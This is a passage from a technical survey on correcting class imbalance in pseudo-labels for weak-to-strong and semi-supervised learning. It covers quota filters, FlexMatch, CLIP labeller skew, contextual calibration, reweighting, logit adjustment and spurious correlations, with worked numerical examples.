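A filter can keep the same fraction of each class, the same number from each class, or numbers that match a known class prior. These rules give different results when the supervisor's labels are unbalanced. In the earlier example, 20% of the pool is "yes", but the supervisor labels 3,200 of the 10,000 items (32%) "yes". Each rule below keeps 4,000 labels.

| Rule | "Yes" labels kept | "No" labels kept | Mix |
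|---|---|---|---|
| Same fraction (40%) | 1,280 | 2,720 | 32:68 |
| Same number | 2,000 | 2,000 | 50:50 |
| Matched to the true prior | 800 | 3,200 | 20:80 |

The equal-fraction rule reproduces the supervisor's bias. The equal-number rule takes 2,000 "yes" labels when only 1,600 of the supervisor's "yes" labels are correct, so at least 400 of the selected labels are wrong, however well confidence ranks them. Matching the prior gives the right mix but requires knowing the prior.

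On the balanced 10,000-item example, all three rules keep 2,000 labels of each kind. The original threshold kept 3,000 "yes" and 1,000 "no" labels, with 95% of each kind correct. The quota drops 1,000 "yes" labels and admits the next 1,000 "no" labels, which are less certain. If 85% of these are correct, 90% of the kept "no" labels are correct, and accuracy over all kept labels falls from 95% to 92.5%. The 85% figure is plausible because 76% of all the "no" labels dropped by the original threshold were correct, and these are the most confident of them. The kept labels are now split 50:50 between "yes" and "no", and their true answers are split 52.5:47.5.

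The drawback could be slightly smaller, because the 2,000 most confident "yes" labels are probably more than 95% correct. But there are now twice as many wrong labels among the "no" items as among the "yes" items.

### Why some of every class must survive

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the student gains from the extra "no" labels. A theorem about two-class tasks gives a rough way to compare the two. Let α be the share of the kept "yes" labels that are wrong and γ the share of the kept "no" labels that are wrong, with α + γ below 1. The student minimises its balanced error on the kept labels, which is the average of its error rates on the two kinds of label. If the mistakes in the labels look random to the student, then

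true balanced error = (balanced error on weak labels − (α + γ) ÷ 2) ÷ (1 − α − γ)

With α and γ both at 5%, for example, a perfect student disagrees with 5% of the weak labels of each kind, and the formula correctly gives it a true error of zero. The student that does best on the weak labels therefore also does best on the true ones, provided there are enough labels to measure its error on each class. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the student's balanced error exceeds the lowest its model family could reach by at most

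1 ÷ (1 − α − γ) × √((d + log(1/δ)) ÷ m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the model family is, and m is the expected number of kept labels in the smaller class.

The bound depends on m, the number of labels kept for the smallest class, and not on the total number of labels. A filter that keeps 100,000 "yes" labels and ten "no" labels has the guarantee for m = 10. If the filter discards every "no" label, m is zero and there is no guarantee, because the student's error on that class cannot be measured.

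In the 10,000-item example, the single threshold gives 1 − α − γ = 0.90 and m = 1,000, and the equal quota gives 0.85 and 2,000. The quota makes the bound about a quarter smaller, because the extra "no" labels lower it more than the lost accuracy raises it. Keeping all 10,000 labels gives 0.60 and 5,000, which would make the bound another tenth smaller. This last result depends on the theorem's main assumption that the supervisor's evidence and the student's evidence are independent once the true class is known. Under that assumption, the mistakes average out, and the surviving "no" items look like a random sample of all "no" items. A student that uses the same pixels as its supervisor can learn the supervisor's systematic mistakes, so the bound is too favourable to unfiltered labels.

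### Matching the mix in the labelled images

He and colleagues set their quotas from the labelled images, which they treat as a random sample of street scenes. If 1% of labelled pixels are poles and the method is to keep 20% of all pixels, it keeps the most confident pole predictions until they make up 0.2% of all pixels. Like distribution alignment, the method aims for a target class mix, but it controls the number of labels kept in each class instead of adjusting average probabilities.

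A threshold cannot separate pixels that have the same confidence. Neural networks are often overconfident, and the network that He and colleagues trained on Cityscapes gave 81.3% of road pixels a confidence of 1. Suppose again that road makes up 35% of pixels, so that its quota is 7% of all pixels. Even the strictest possible threshold keeps every tied road pixel, or 28.5% of all pixels, which is four times the quota. If the other classes meet their quotas exactly, road ends up with 69% of the kept labels instead of 35%. Pole pixels vary more in confidence, so a threshold can meet their quota, but their share of the kept labels still shrinks because too many road pixels are kept.

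He and colleagues remove the surplus with a method they call distribution alignment and random sampling (DARS). After thresholding, they count the kept pixels of each class and randomly discard enough to reach the quota. In this example, that means keeping about a quarter of the tied road pixels. They argue that random selection also spreads the kept pixels over more of the image.

The remaining mismatch between the class mix of the labelled pixels and that of the kept weak labels, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.0491 with a single threshold and 0.0005 with DARS. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme, lowered the single-threshold figure only to 0.0357. A two-class mix that shifts from 50:50 to 75:25 gives 0.144, so the mismatch under a single threshold was moderate. However, the divergence hardly changes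 when small classes shrink. A class with 0.1% of the pixels could fall to a tenth of its share and add only 0.0014.

The next table gives the IoU for four classes and the averages over the 13 smaller classes and all 19. The networks were trained on true labels for an eighth of the 2,975 Cityscapes training images and weak labels for the rest. With true labels for every image, the mean IoU was 73.8%.

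| Weak labels | Road | Pole | Truck | Train | 13 smaller classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 45.8% | 38.4% | 33.0% | 47.2% | 60.8% |
| *One round* | | | | | | |
| Single threshold | 97.4% | 47.6% | 49.0% | 38.0% | 54.0% | 65.7% |
| Same fraction per class | 97.1% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 35.5% | 55.0% | 66.3% |
| DARS | 97.1% | 50.8% | 57.6% | 44.3% | 57.9% | 68.0% |
| *Two rounds* | | | | | | |
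| Single threshold | 97.5% | 47.2% | 49.5% | 47.3% | 55.2% | 66.6% |
| Same fraction per class | 97.8% | 51.7% | 53.1% | 24.2% | 56.1% | 67.2% |
| DARS | 97.2% | 50.9% | 67.7% | 48.7% | 60.6% | 69.6% |

The single threshold still raised the small classes' average by nearly seven points and provided about two-thirds of the gain that DARS made in one round. Correcting the class mix added 2.3 points to the mean IoU after one round and 3.0 after two. Almost all of this came from the smaller classes, while road lost 0.3 points.

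The equal-fraction rule was only 0.6 points better than the single threshold in both cases, and in the second round its score for trains fell from 35.5% to 24.2%. The rule gives a small quota to a class that the network rarely predicts, so poor early performance on a class can make later performance worse. Trains are rare enough in the labelled images that chance could also explain much of the drop.

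Quotas helped trucks far more than poles. He et al. separate classes that are small because they seldom appear, such as trucks, from classes that appear in most scenes but cover few pixels, such as poles and traffic signs. Self-training gave the network more examples of the rare classes. Poles and signs were already in most images, but the network was less accurate on small objects, so their weak labels were poor. Changing the number of labels with a quota can do little to improve their quality.

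### How well a labelled sample gives the quota

In *Class-Distribution-Aware Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Multi-Label Learning*, Xie, Niu and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of quota for photographs that can have several labels at once, such as sky, cloud and mountain. If 8% of the labelled photographs contain a dog, their method labels the 8% of unlabelled photographs with the highest dog scores as containing one. A variant uses only the most confident part of that 8%. They point out that even a network that ranked every photograph perfectly would need the right class share to set the cutoff. The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues needs the share of "yes" items for the same reason.

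Xie and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2/n − 2/m, a class's share among n labelled examples differs from its share among m unlabelled ones by at most

√(log n ÷ 2n) + √(log m ÷ 2m)

With 1,000 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled examples, this bound comes to 7.5 percentage points, which is tolerable for a class with half the examples but too loose to be useful for a class with 1%. The typical error for the rarer class is much smaller, at about 0.3 points, but that could still easily make its quota nearly a third too large or too small.

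In segmentation, the estimate is worse than one would expect from the number of labelled pixels. An eighth of the Cityscapes training set has millions of labelled pixels but only about 370 images, and all the train pixels come from the few images that contain a train.

### FlexMatch: counting confident labels

A filter can also adjust its thresholds during training without any target mix. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, count how many unlabelled images of each predicted class pass a fixed threshold, usually 0.95, and treat a low count as a sign that the network has not yet learned the class. The class with the highest count keeps the full threshold, and every other class gets a lower one:

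threshold of class c = fixed threshold × (count for c ÷ highest count)

Their final version bends the ratio x to x ÷ (2 − x), which lowers the threshold further for classes with low counts.

In the 10,000-item example, 3,000 "yes" labels and 1,000 "no" labels pass 0.9, so the simple formula lowers the "no" threshold to 0.3. The top probability in a yes/no task is never below 0.5, so all 5,000 "no" labels pass, and the mix changes from 75:25 to 37.5:62.5. Zhang and colleagues also use a warm-up rule: as long as the number of labels below the fixed threshold exceeds the highest class count, the formula divides by that number instead of the class count. Here 6,000 labels are below the threshold, so the "yes" and "no" thresholds fall to 0.45 and 0.15 and every label passes. The method suits tasks with many classes, where the top probability can be below 0.3 and a threshold at that level still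 removes some labels.

The counts measure learning only if the classes are about equally common. On CIFAR-100, whose classes are the same size, FlexMatch lowered the error rate from FixMatch's 46.4% to 39.9% with four labelled images per class. On SVHN, a set of photographed digits in which some digits are much more common, it raised the error rate from 2.0% to 6.7% with 1,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the rarer digits. A class with a third as many images as the largest class never gets more than a third of the largest class's count, so even when the network has learned it perfectly, its threshold stays near 0.19 and admits wrong labels throughout training. On ImageNet, where the imbalance is slight, with 732 to 1,300 images per class, FlexMatch had a lower error rate than FixMatch, 41.9% compared with 43.7%.

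### Two signals for one threshold

FlexMatch relies on the network's own confidence, which can be high for a class because the network has learned it or because it predicts that class too often. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* uses labelled images to tell these apart, with this formula for each class:

threshold = base − 0.1 × (1 − accuracy) + 0.05 × (predicted share ÷ labelled share − 1)

Accuracy is measured on labelled pixels of the class, and the two shares are the class's share of the predictions on unlabelled images and its share of the true labels. If the base is 0.95 and the network gets 40% of a class right and predicts it half as often as it should, the threshold falls by 0.06 for difficulty and 0.025 for under-prediction, to 0.865. If a class is predicted three times as often as it should be, its threshold rises by 0.1, minus its reduction for difficulty. These changes are much smaller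 than FlexMatch's.

Each signal was tested on sonar images, 2% of which had true labels. Together, the signals raised recall on the rare classes from 62.5% with a fixed threshold to 86.4%. Precision on those classes also rose, from 77.6% to 84.0%, even though the filter accepted less certain labels. This was probably because better labels early in training gave a better network later. The fixed threshold had discarded 17.8% of the predictions for rare classes and 9.5% of those for common classes. With both signals, the filter discarded 10.4% of each, so it no longer changed the balance between the two groups.

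The case for the method is weaker on street scenes. On ACDC with 2% of the labels, the full system, which also has a component that separates objects from background noise, reached a mean IoU of 61.7%, compared with 59.6% for the best rival. When both used an older image encoder, the scores were 45.6% and 45.1%. Differences this small are within the variation between runs. The system did lead clearly, by 9.8 points, on motorcycles, one of the rarest classes. A controlled test that added artificial fog to driving scenes, and equivalent noise to sonar and underwater images, also supports the general diagnosis. Noise and class imbalance together made the filter discard 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points more of the rare-class predictions than the sum of their separate effects.

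Both signals can miss a skew that comes only from confidence. In the 10,000-item example, the supervisor is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" and predicts them equally often, so the formula lowers both thresholds from 0.9 to 0.88 and most of the 3:1 skew remains. The signals change once a student has learned the skew. In the four-group example, the student with the 3:1 prior correctly labels 76% of the "no" items and answers "no" 40% of the time, which lowers the "no" threshold to 0.866. Its confidence on the clearest "no" items is 0.864, so the filter would still reject them unless the formula used larger weights.

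### A language model sorting sales calls

In *DialogGraph-LLM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) apply class-specific thresholds to a language model that accepts audio input. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a seven-billion-parameter model, to sort recorded Mandarin sales calls into four levels of interest in buying. The model also labels unlabelled calls for its own further training, so it is both supervisor and student.

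The threshold for each level is a global threshold multiplied by the ratio of the model's average probability for that level to its average for the most common level. The global threshold starts at 0.9. If the model's average probability for level A is then a fifth of its average for B, the most common level, the threshold for A is 0.18. A call rated 70% B and 28% A would miss the threshold for B but clear the one for A by more than the required margin of 0.06, so it would become a candidate for A. To limit the harm, a second step ranks the candidates at each level every five epochs and adds only the most confident 10% to the training set.

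Using a single global threshold instead of class-specific ones lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 73.6%. Liu and colleagues do not report scores for each level with the global threshold, so it is unclear whether the gain from class-specific thresholds came from the rare levels. With class-specific thresholds, the F1 scores were 84% and 85% for two levels but only 45% and 42% for the other two. The overall F1 score, weighted by level size, was 76.8%, so the two weak levels must make up only about a sixth to a fifth of the calls.

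## Zero-shot labellers that favour some answers

The supervisors for the street scenes and the long-tailed images learned from labelled examples of their task, so an uneven mix of classes in those examples could explain part of their skew. A zero-shot labeller is a general model that labels data from a written description of each class, without any examples. It can still heavily favour some classes when the data contain equal numbers of each. Most of the measurements in this section come from photographs and medical images, and a smaller number come from language models.

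### CLIP on a balanced collection

*Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, to label the 1.3 million training photographs of ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are nearly equal in size. CLIP compares each photograph with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and turns the similarities into probabilities. It put more than 3,500 photographs in one class, about three times as many as belong there, and very few in some others. CLIP's own training images were roughly balanced, so imbalance there is not an obvious explanation.

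A confidence filter made the imbalance worse. The kept labels became more uneven as the threshold rose, and at 0.95, more than 60 classes had no labels left.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the skew to classes that look alike. They averaged CLIP's image features for each class and measured the distances between these averages. The ten classes with the fewest labels usually had very close neighbours, unlike the ten with the most. If CLIP gives a photograph a probability of 0.50 for its true class and 0.45 for a similar one, the label is correct but a strict threshold will discard it. A slightly different photograph of the same class may get the similar class's label.

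A network that learned from a few balanced labels also favoured some classes. With four labelled images from each CIFAR-10 class and a balanced unlabelled pool, FixMatch's pseudo-labels were unevenly spread across the classes throughout training, and it often labelled ships as planes. CReST cannot correct this, because it sets its quotas from the labelled class sizes, which are all equal here.

Wang and colleagues tested what the skew does to a student by keeping CLIP's labels with a confidence of at least 0.95 and treating them as true labels. They then trained a student of similar size on these labels with FixMatch, which added its own pseudo-labels for the other photographs. The student reached 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59.6% for CLIP.

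### Subtracting the average prediction

Their remedy changes the network's scores before the filter sees them. A network gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. Wang and colleagues keep a running average p̂ of the predicted probabilities on unlabelled images and use it to adjust the logit f of each class k:

adjusted f(k) = f(k) − λ × log p̂(k)

The constant λ, which they set to 0.5, controls the strength of the correction. With λ = 1, the rule is the same as distribution alignment with equal classes as the target. For the earlier supervisor, which gives "yes" an average probability of 0.56, full alignment raised the probability of a "no" from 0.88 to 0.903, which passes a threshold of 0.9. With λ = 0.5, it rises only to 0.892 and fails.

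A second change adds λ × log p̂(k) to the student's logits when computing the training loss, so the student has to score a neglected class higher to get the same loss. CPG makes the same adjustment but uses label counts instead of average predictions.

With both changes, the student reached 68.3%, which is 12.6 points higher than without them. In separate runs, raising the threshold for CLIP's labels from 0.2 to 0.9 increased the corrected student's accuracy from 55.9% to 67.7%, and 0.95 gave the same result. Accurate but very uneven labels were therefore better than more even but less accurate ones when training corrected for the skew. Wang and colleagues did not repeat these runs without the correction.

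They report a gain of 26 points over FixMatch's 43.6% on ImageNet with 0.2% of the images labelled. Debiasing raised the score to 47.9%, and most of the remaining gain came from adding CLIP's labels for images that the network was unsure about.

The rule doesn't need to know the class mix, but it pushes predictions towards equal classes whatever the true mix is. Suppose 20% of a pool is truly "yes" and the supervisor's average prediction is correctly 20%. With λ = 0.5, the rule doubles the odds of "yes" on every item. Wang and colleagues also tested long-tailed pools, where the rule raised FixMatch from 67.3% to 79.2% at an imbalance ratio of 100. But the test images were balanced, so a push towards equal classes was likely to help.

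### Answer words and positions in language models

Language models favour some answers over others when they label text. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with prompts that contained a few solved examples. It favoured answers that were frequent among the examples and answers near the end of the prompt. It also favoured words that are common in its training text, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia". A prompt with three "yes" examples and one "no" can therefore skew a supervisor's labels much as a skewed training set would.

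Language models answering multiple-choice questions also prefer particular option letters. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) cites work that identifies this preference as an intrinsic cause of their bias towards some options. Reordering the options, as Guo and Yang did, exposes the preference.

Zhao and colleagues propose a correction called contextual calibration, which needs no further training data. It replaces the item in the prompt with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each answer. Any departure from equal probabilities must then come from the prompt or the model. The method divides each real item's answer probabilities by the recorded ones and rescales the results to add up to one.

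Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3 when the input is "N/A". If it then gives "yes" 0.6 on a real item, dividing by these probabilities produces 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86 for "yes" and 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.33 for "no". After the two values are rescaled to sum to 1, "yes" has a probability of 0.39, so the label changes from "yes" to "no". A threshold of 0.9 on the calibrated probabilities is equivalent to thresholds of 0.955 on the original "yes" probabilities and 0.794 on the original "no" probabilities. CDMAD applies the same idea to an image classifier by showing it a single-colour picture.

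The stand-in text is a weak point because "N/A" may affect a model's answers in ways unrelated to the task. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead joins random words from the unlabelled texts into strings of average text length, and averages the answer probabilities over several such strings. According to the survey, both versions have trouble with inputs of several sentences when they estimate the bias inaccurately. A later method, batch calibration, estimates the bias from a batch of inputs.

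The model's average prediction over real inputs reflects both its preference for some answers and the true class mix. If 20% of the pool is truly "yes", dividing by this average also removes some of the real difference between the classes, as Wang and colleagues' rule does. The model's prediction on a content-free text does not depend on the pool, so it is safer when the class mix is unknown, provided the text resembles the real inputs closely enough.

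Current models may have weaker preferences or favour different answers. Checking this with content-free text takes only a few extra queries, so there is little reason to assume that an old result still applies.

### Why confident answers can be more skewed than the rest

Contextual calibration treats a labeller's preference for one answer as a constant added to that answer's log-odds, which for "yes" are log(P(yes)/P(no)). Such a constant distorts the confident labels more than the others.

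Suppose a calibrated supervisor gets 80% of each class right on a balanced yes/no task, and its log-odds follow a bell curve within each class. The table shows the effect of adding 0.85 to every item's log-odds, which is the preference that a 70:30 answer to "N/A" implies.

| Threshold | Labels kept | "Yes" share of kept labels | "Yes" labels correct | "No" labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% | 71% | 88% |
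| 0.8 | 58% | 71% | 85% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 77% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 82% | 95% | 99% |

Few items have extreme scores in either direction, so a small shift in the scores changes their number by a large proportion. Labels for the favoured answer are also less accurate, because they include borderline items from the other class. CLIP likewise had lower precision in many of the classes it predicted most often.

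Subtracting the 0.85 before filtering restores a 50:50 mix at every threshold. At 0.9, it leaves 34% of the pool labelled, compared with 37% without the subtraction. When the skew comes from a preference for one answer, it is therefore better to correct the supervisor's scores than to repair the training set afterwards. A real preference may vary from item to item, and subtracting a constant would then remove only its average.

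### Class weights

Prior reweighting takes over once the skewed labels are already in the training set. Its simplest form multiplies the loss on each example by a weight for its class:

weight of class k = target share of k ÷ retained share of k

In the 10,000-item example, the filter kept 3,000 "yes" labels and 1,000 "no" labels from a balanced pool. The weights are 0.50 ÷ 0.75 = 0.67 for "yes" and 0.50 ÷ 0.25 = 2 for "no", so each class has a total weight of 2,000.

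Uneven weights make the training set less informative, because the result depends more heavily on fewer examples. A formula from survey statistics measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 4,000 and their squares to 3,000 × 0.44 + 1,000 × 4 = 5,333, which gives 16,000,000 ÷ 5,333 = 3,000. An average over the 4,000 weighted labels is about as noisy as one over 3,000 evenly weighted labels. Weighting therefore wastes less data than balancing the classes by discarding 2,000 "yes" labels, which would leave only 2,000 labels.

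Reweighting has greater drawbacks when a filter nearly empties a class. The sky-image filter kept 3,418 labels, of which about 15 were mixed skies. Restoring the original class shares would give each of these 15 a weight of about eight and reduce the effective sample size to roughly 2,000. One wrong label among them would then count as much as about eight wrong labels with a weight of one. Reweighting cannot help a class with no labels left, such as the 60 classes that CLIP lost at a threshold of 0.95.

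### Logit adjustment

The alternative is to leave the loss alone and shift the student's logits. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, set out two versions of this for a student that should do equally well on every class. Write π(k) for the share of class k in the training set. The first version trains the student normally and changes only its predictions, by choosing the class with the highest value of

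f(k) − τ × log π(k)

With τ = 1, this is the formula of Saerens and colleagues applied to logits, with equal class priors as the target. The second version adds τ × log π(k) to the logits only during training, as CPG does.

Both versions give the same result as class weights if the student can learn the probabilities exactly. As before, when an item is 60% likely to be "no", a student with the 3:1 prior gives "no" a probability of only one-third.

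- Class weights count each "no" label three times as heavily as each "yes" label, so the student learns odds of 3 to 2, which is 60%.
- Logit adjustment subtracts log 0.75 = −0.29 from the "yes" logit and log 0.25 = −1.39 from the "no" logit. The "no" logit gains 1.10 on the other, which triples the odds and again gives 60%.

Menon and colleagues prove a more general result. They assign each class k any positive number δ(k), weight the loss on class y by δ(y) ÷ π(y), and require the score of class y to exceed that of each other class y′ by an extra margin of log(δ(y′) ÷ δ(y)). With unlimited data, the student that minimises this loss also has the lowest possible balanced error. Setting every δ to 1 gives plain class weights, and setting δ = π gives logit adjustment. Values in between split the correction between weights and margins.

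Applying both at full strength corrects twice. In the example, it multiplies the odds of "no" by nine instead of three. Menon and colleagues warn against a similar mistake, adjusting the logits both during training and afterwards. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested a double correction on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100. Drawing each class equally often gave 45.8% accuracy and logit adjustment gave 47.2%, but using both gave 45.0%. Compared with logit adjustment alone, using both raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common ones from 62.4% to 48.7%.

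All of this assumes label shift, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) states for the adjusted loss. A confidence filter breaks that assumption, so the 3:1 class shares may overstate or understate the prior the student has learned.

*Prior2Posterior* (2024) addresses this by using the student's average prediction on the target data as the prior, in place of the training set's class shares. In twelve comparisons on long-tailed photographs, this raised accuracy by 0.22 to 1.67 points. It is a sensible check on a filtered student, since an unskewed student will average about 50:50 and need no correction. But the average can understate a skew. In the four-group example, the student with the 3:1 prior gives "yes" an average probability of 0.59. Correcting for 59:41 multiplies the odds of "no" by less than 1.5 when they should triple, so the student still gets the 65% group wrong.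 Repeating the correction until the average reaches 50% would correct the remaining error.

### When loss weights stop working

A large network can often fit every label in its training set, and class weights then have much less effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image network to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 pictures of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but this effect had largely vanished after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, slightly more than networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

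This happens because, once the network fits every training label, it can keep lowering its loss by making all its logits larger, and the examples closest to the border between the classes come to dominate the remaining loss. For linear models, earlier theory shows that the border settles where its distance from the nearest examples on both sides is greatest, so only the positions of those examples matter. Doubling an example's weight has the same effect as moving its logit by at most log 2 ≈ 0.69, which makes little difference once the logits are in the tens. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) works out this explanation formally.

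Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, which resembles training on weak labels, and the effect of the weights still faded because the network fitted the wrong labels too. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, preserved part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same difference on CIFAR-10. It also found that the weights kept affecting logistic regression when the classes overlapped, so a student with a simple classifier on frozen features may still benefit from them.

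When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training data, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Removing examples takes away some of those nearest the boundary between the classes, whereas weighting keeps them all. Discarding 2,000 "yes" labels might therefore work better than weighting for a student that trains until it fits every label, although the student then has fewer labels to learn from.

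Class weights should still have an effect on a language model that trains briefly. Byrd and Lipton repeated the test with BERT, an early language model, on judging whether two sentences mean the same. With the more extreme weights, the share of predictions going to each answer took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while people usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four.

Menon and colleagues propose logit adjustment to avoid the problem. When the adjustment is applied after training, its effect cannot fade, because no training follows. The table gives their balanced error (lower is better) on long-tailed sets of photographs with true labels. The last row uses the value of τ that gave the best result, so its error is somewhat optimistic.

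| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2% | 61.6% | 53.1% | 38.7% |
| Adjusted after training, τ = 1 | 22.6% | 58.2% | 49.7% | 34.0% |
| Adjusted in the loss, τ = 1 | 22.3% | 56.1% | 48.9% | 33.6% |
| Adjusted after training, best τ | 19.1% | 57.9% | 49.6% | 33.8% |

Logit adjustment can have little effect on a student that fits all its training data. Such a student might give "yes" a probability of 99.9% on a borderline item, and tripling the odds of "no" lowers that only to 99.7%. Menon and colleagues recommend calibrating the probabilities first or tuning τ, and tuning helped most on CIFAR-10.

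The effect of adjusting the logits inside the loss may also fade with long training. For an example that the student gets right by a wide margin, adding a constant to the logits changes the loss almost exactly as a class weight would. In the 3:1 example, the equivalent weights are 3 for "no" and one-third for "yes". The gains in the table therefore show that the method works at normal training lengths. Another method, which trains normally at first and adds class weights later, did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (23.0% and 58.0%) but better on iNaturalist (32.0%), so weights are still useful when they are introduced at the right time.

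### Tumour slides with two thresholds

Xu and colleagues, who labelled medical images with vision-language models, used a filter that contains a prior correction, although they do not describe it as one. The task, PatchCamelyon (PCAM), is to decide whether a small image of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer that has spread, as half of the 327,680 images do. The supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on 15 million figures and captions from biomedical papers.

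Without a filter, 72.8% of BiomedCLIP's labels were correct. Xu and colleagues then kept an image as positive if BiomedCLIP gave cancer a probability of at least 0.70, and as negative if it gave at most 0.03. The filter kept about 51% of the images and raised label accuracy to 83.6%, so about 62% of the discarded labels were correct.

The filter requires 70% confidence for a positive label and 97% for a negative one, which is equivalent to raising every image's log-odds of cancer by 1.31 and then requiring about 90% confidence for either label. In log-odds of cancer, the original thresholds are 0.85 and −3.48, and their midpoint is −1.31. Adding 1.31 moves them to 2.16 and −2.16, which correspond to cancer probabilities of 0.897 and 0.103.

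A shift of 1.31 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of cancer by 3.7. This would correct a supervisor that had learned a cancer rate of 21% for a collection where the rate is 50%. For two classes, any pair of unequal thresholds is equivalent to a prior correction and one common threshold. With more than two classes, separate thresholds can also change the assigned class, as they did for road and pole pixels.

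It is unclear whether the shift was the right size for BiomedCLIP, because Xu and colleagues do not report how many kept labels were positive or what a single threshold would have kept. The supervisor was still overconfident after the shift, since the kept labels all had an adjusted confidence of at least 90% but only 83.6% of them were correct.

The effect of filtering depended on how many true labels the student also had. With 20 or fewer, filtering lowered the AUC of a DenseNet-121 student, a small image network, by 0.005 to 0.007 compared with using every weak label. With 50 or more, it raised AUC by 0.01 to 0.03. Xu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between the quantity and quality of weak labels. When true labels are very scarce, the student learns more from having as many weak labels as possible, but when there are more true labels, the supervisor's systematic mistakes are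 the main thing that lowers its performance. The loss with 20 or fewer true labels is too small to matter much, and they tested the filter on only one type of student.

The gain at the high end is also less useful than it looks, because weak labels were hurting the student there. With 1,000 true labels, the student reached an AUC of 0.936 without weak labels and 0.857 with 50,000 unfiltered ones, so a gain of 0.03 from filtering would recover less than half of the loss. Filtering would have added to an existing benefit only at around 50 true labels, where unfiltered weak labels raised AUC from 0.832 to 0.846.

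Xu and colleagues also trained students on true labels corrupted at random to match BiomedCLIP's 27.2% error rate. These students reached AUCs of 0.938 to 0.958, about 0.1 higher than students trained on the same number of BiomedCLIP's labels. BiomedCLIP's mistakes depend on features of the images, so a student can learn them, unlike random mistakes. Adding a constant to the student's log-odds does not change AUC, so it would not narrow this gap. Most of the damage on PCAM therefore probably came from mistakes about particular kinds of tissue, which a better class mix would not have corrected.

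## Spurious correlations: a filter that removed the minority and helped

Mistakes on particular kinds of image, like those BiomedCLIP probably made on the tumour slides, can come from imbalance within each class. If nearly every waterbird in a training set appears over water, a model can learn to recognise water instead of the bird, and it will then mislabel a duck standing in a field. The link between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data without determining it.

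Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied how spurious correlations affect a strong student. Their remedy includes a confidence filter that dropped mostly unusual images, such as ducks in fields, yet on average the retrained student did better on the kind of image it had trouble with. All their experiments used image classifiers with frozen features.

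### Groups within a class

Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs, has two classes and two backgrounds, which make four groups. Its training images divide as follows.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water are the minority. Together they make up 5% of all the images, and each group makes up 5% of its class.

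Liu and colleagues track the minority's share of the images whose true labels train the supervisor (the labelled share, η_ℓ) and its share of the pool that the supervisor then labels for the student (the unlabelled share, η_u). In practice the supervisor is usually already trained, so η_ℓ is fixed, but whoever collects the pool can influence η_u.

### When the two shares differ

The theory covers a simplified task in which the supervisor and student each predict a number by fitting a linear layer on fixed features. The core features determine the answer in every group, and a few group features reflect which group an item comes from. Both models can represent the right answer, and they make errors only because the supervisor's labelled data are limited and noisy. The student needs no more group features than its supervisor, and usually fewer, so it wastes less of the data.

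The formulas are simplest when the student has plenty of weak labels and represents the groups in a way unrelated to the supervisor's:

supervisor's error = c × [k + D × (η_t − η_ℓ)²]

student's error = c × [1 + D × (η_u − η_ℓ)²]

Here η_t is the minority share in the test data. The constant c rises with the noise in the true labels and falls as the supervisor gets more true labels. The number k is one more than the number of group features the supervisor uses, so it is at least 2. D is the squared distance between the two groups in the supervisor's features, divided by the variance within a group.

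The squares arise because a line fitted to noisy points is most accurate near the middle of those points, and its error grows with the square of the distance from there. η_ℓ sets the middle of the points the supervisor is fitted to. A student that cannot represent the supervisor's group features learns the supervisor's answers averaged over the pool, so it inherits the supervisor's error at the middle of the pool, which η_u sets.

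Subtracting one error from the other gives the student's gain:

gain = c × [k − 1 + D × ((η_t − η_ℓ)² − (η_u − η_ℓ)²)]

The gain therefore shrinks with the square of the difference between the two shares. The table shows the errors, in units of c, for a balanced test (η_t = 0.5) with one group feature and the groups about 4.5 standard deviations apart (k = 2, D = 20).

| Labelled share | Unlabelled share | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
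|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
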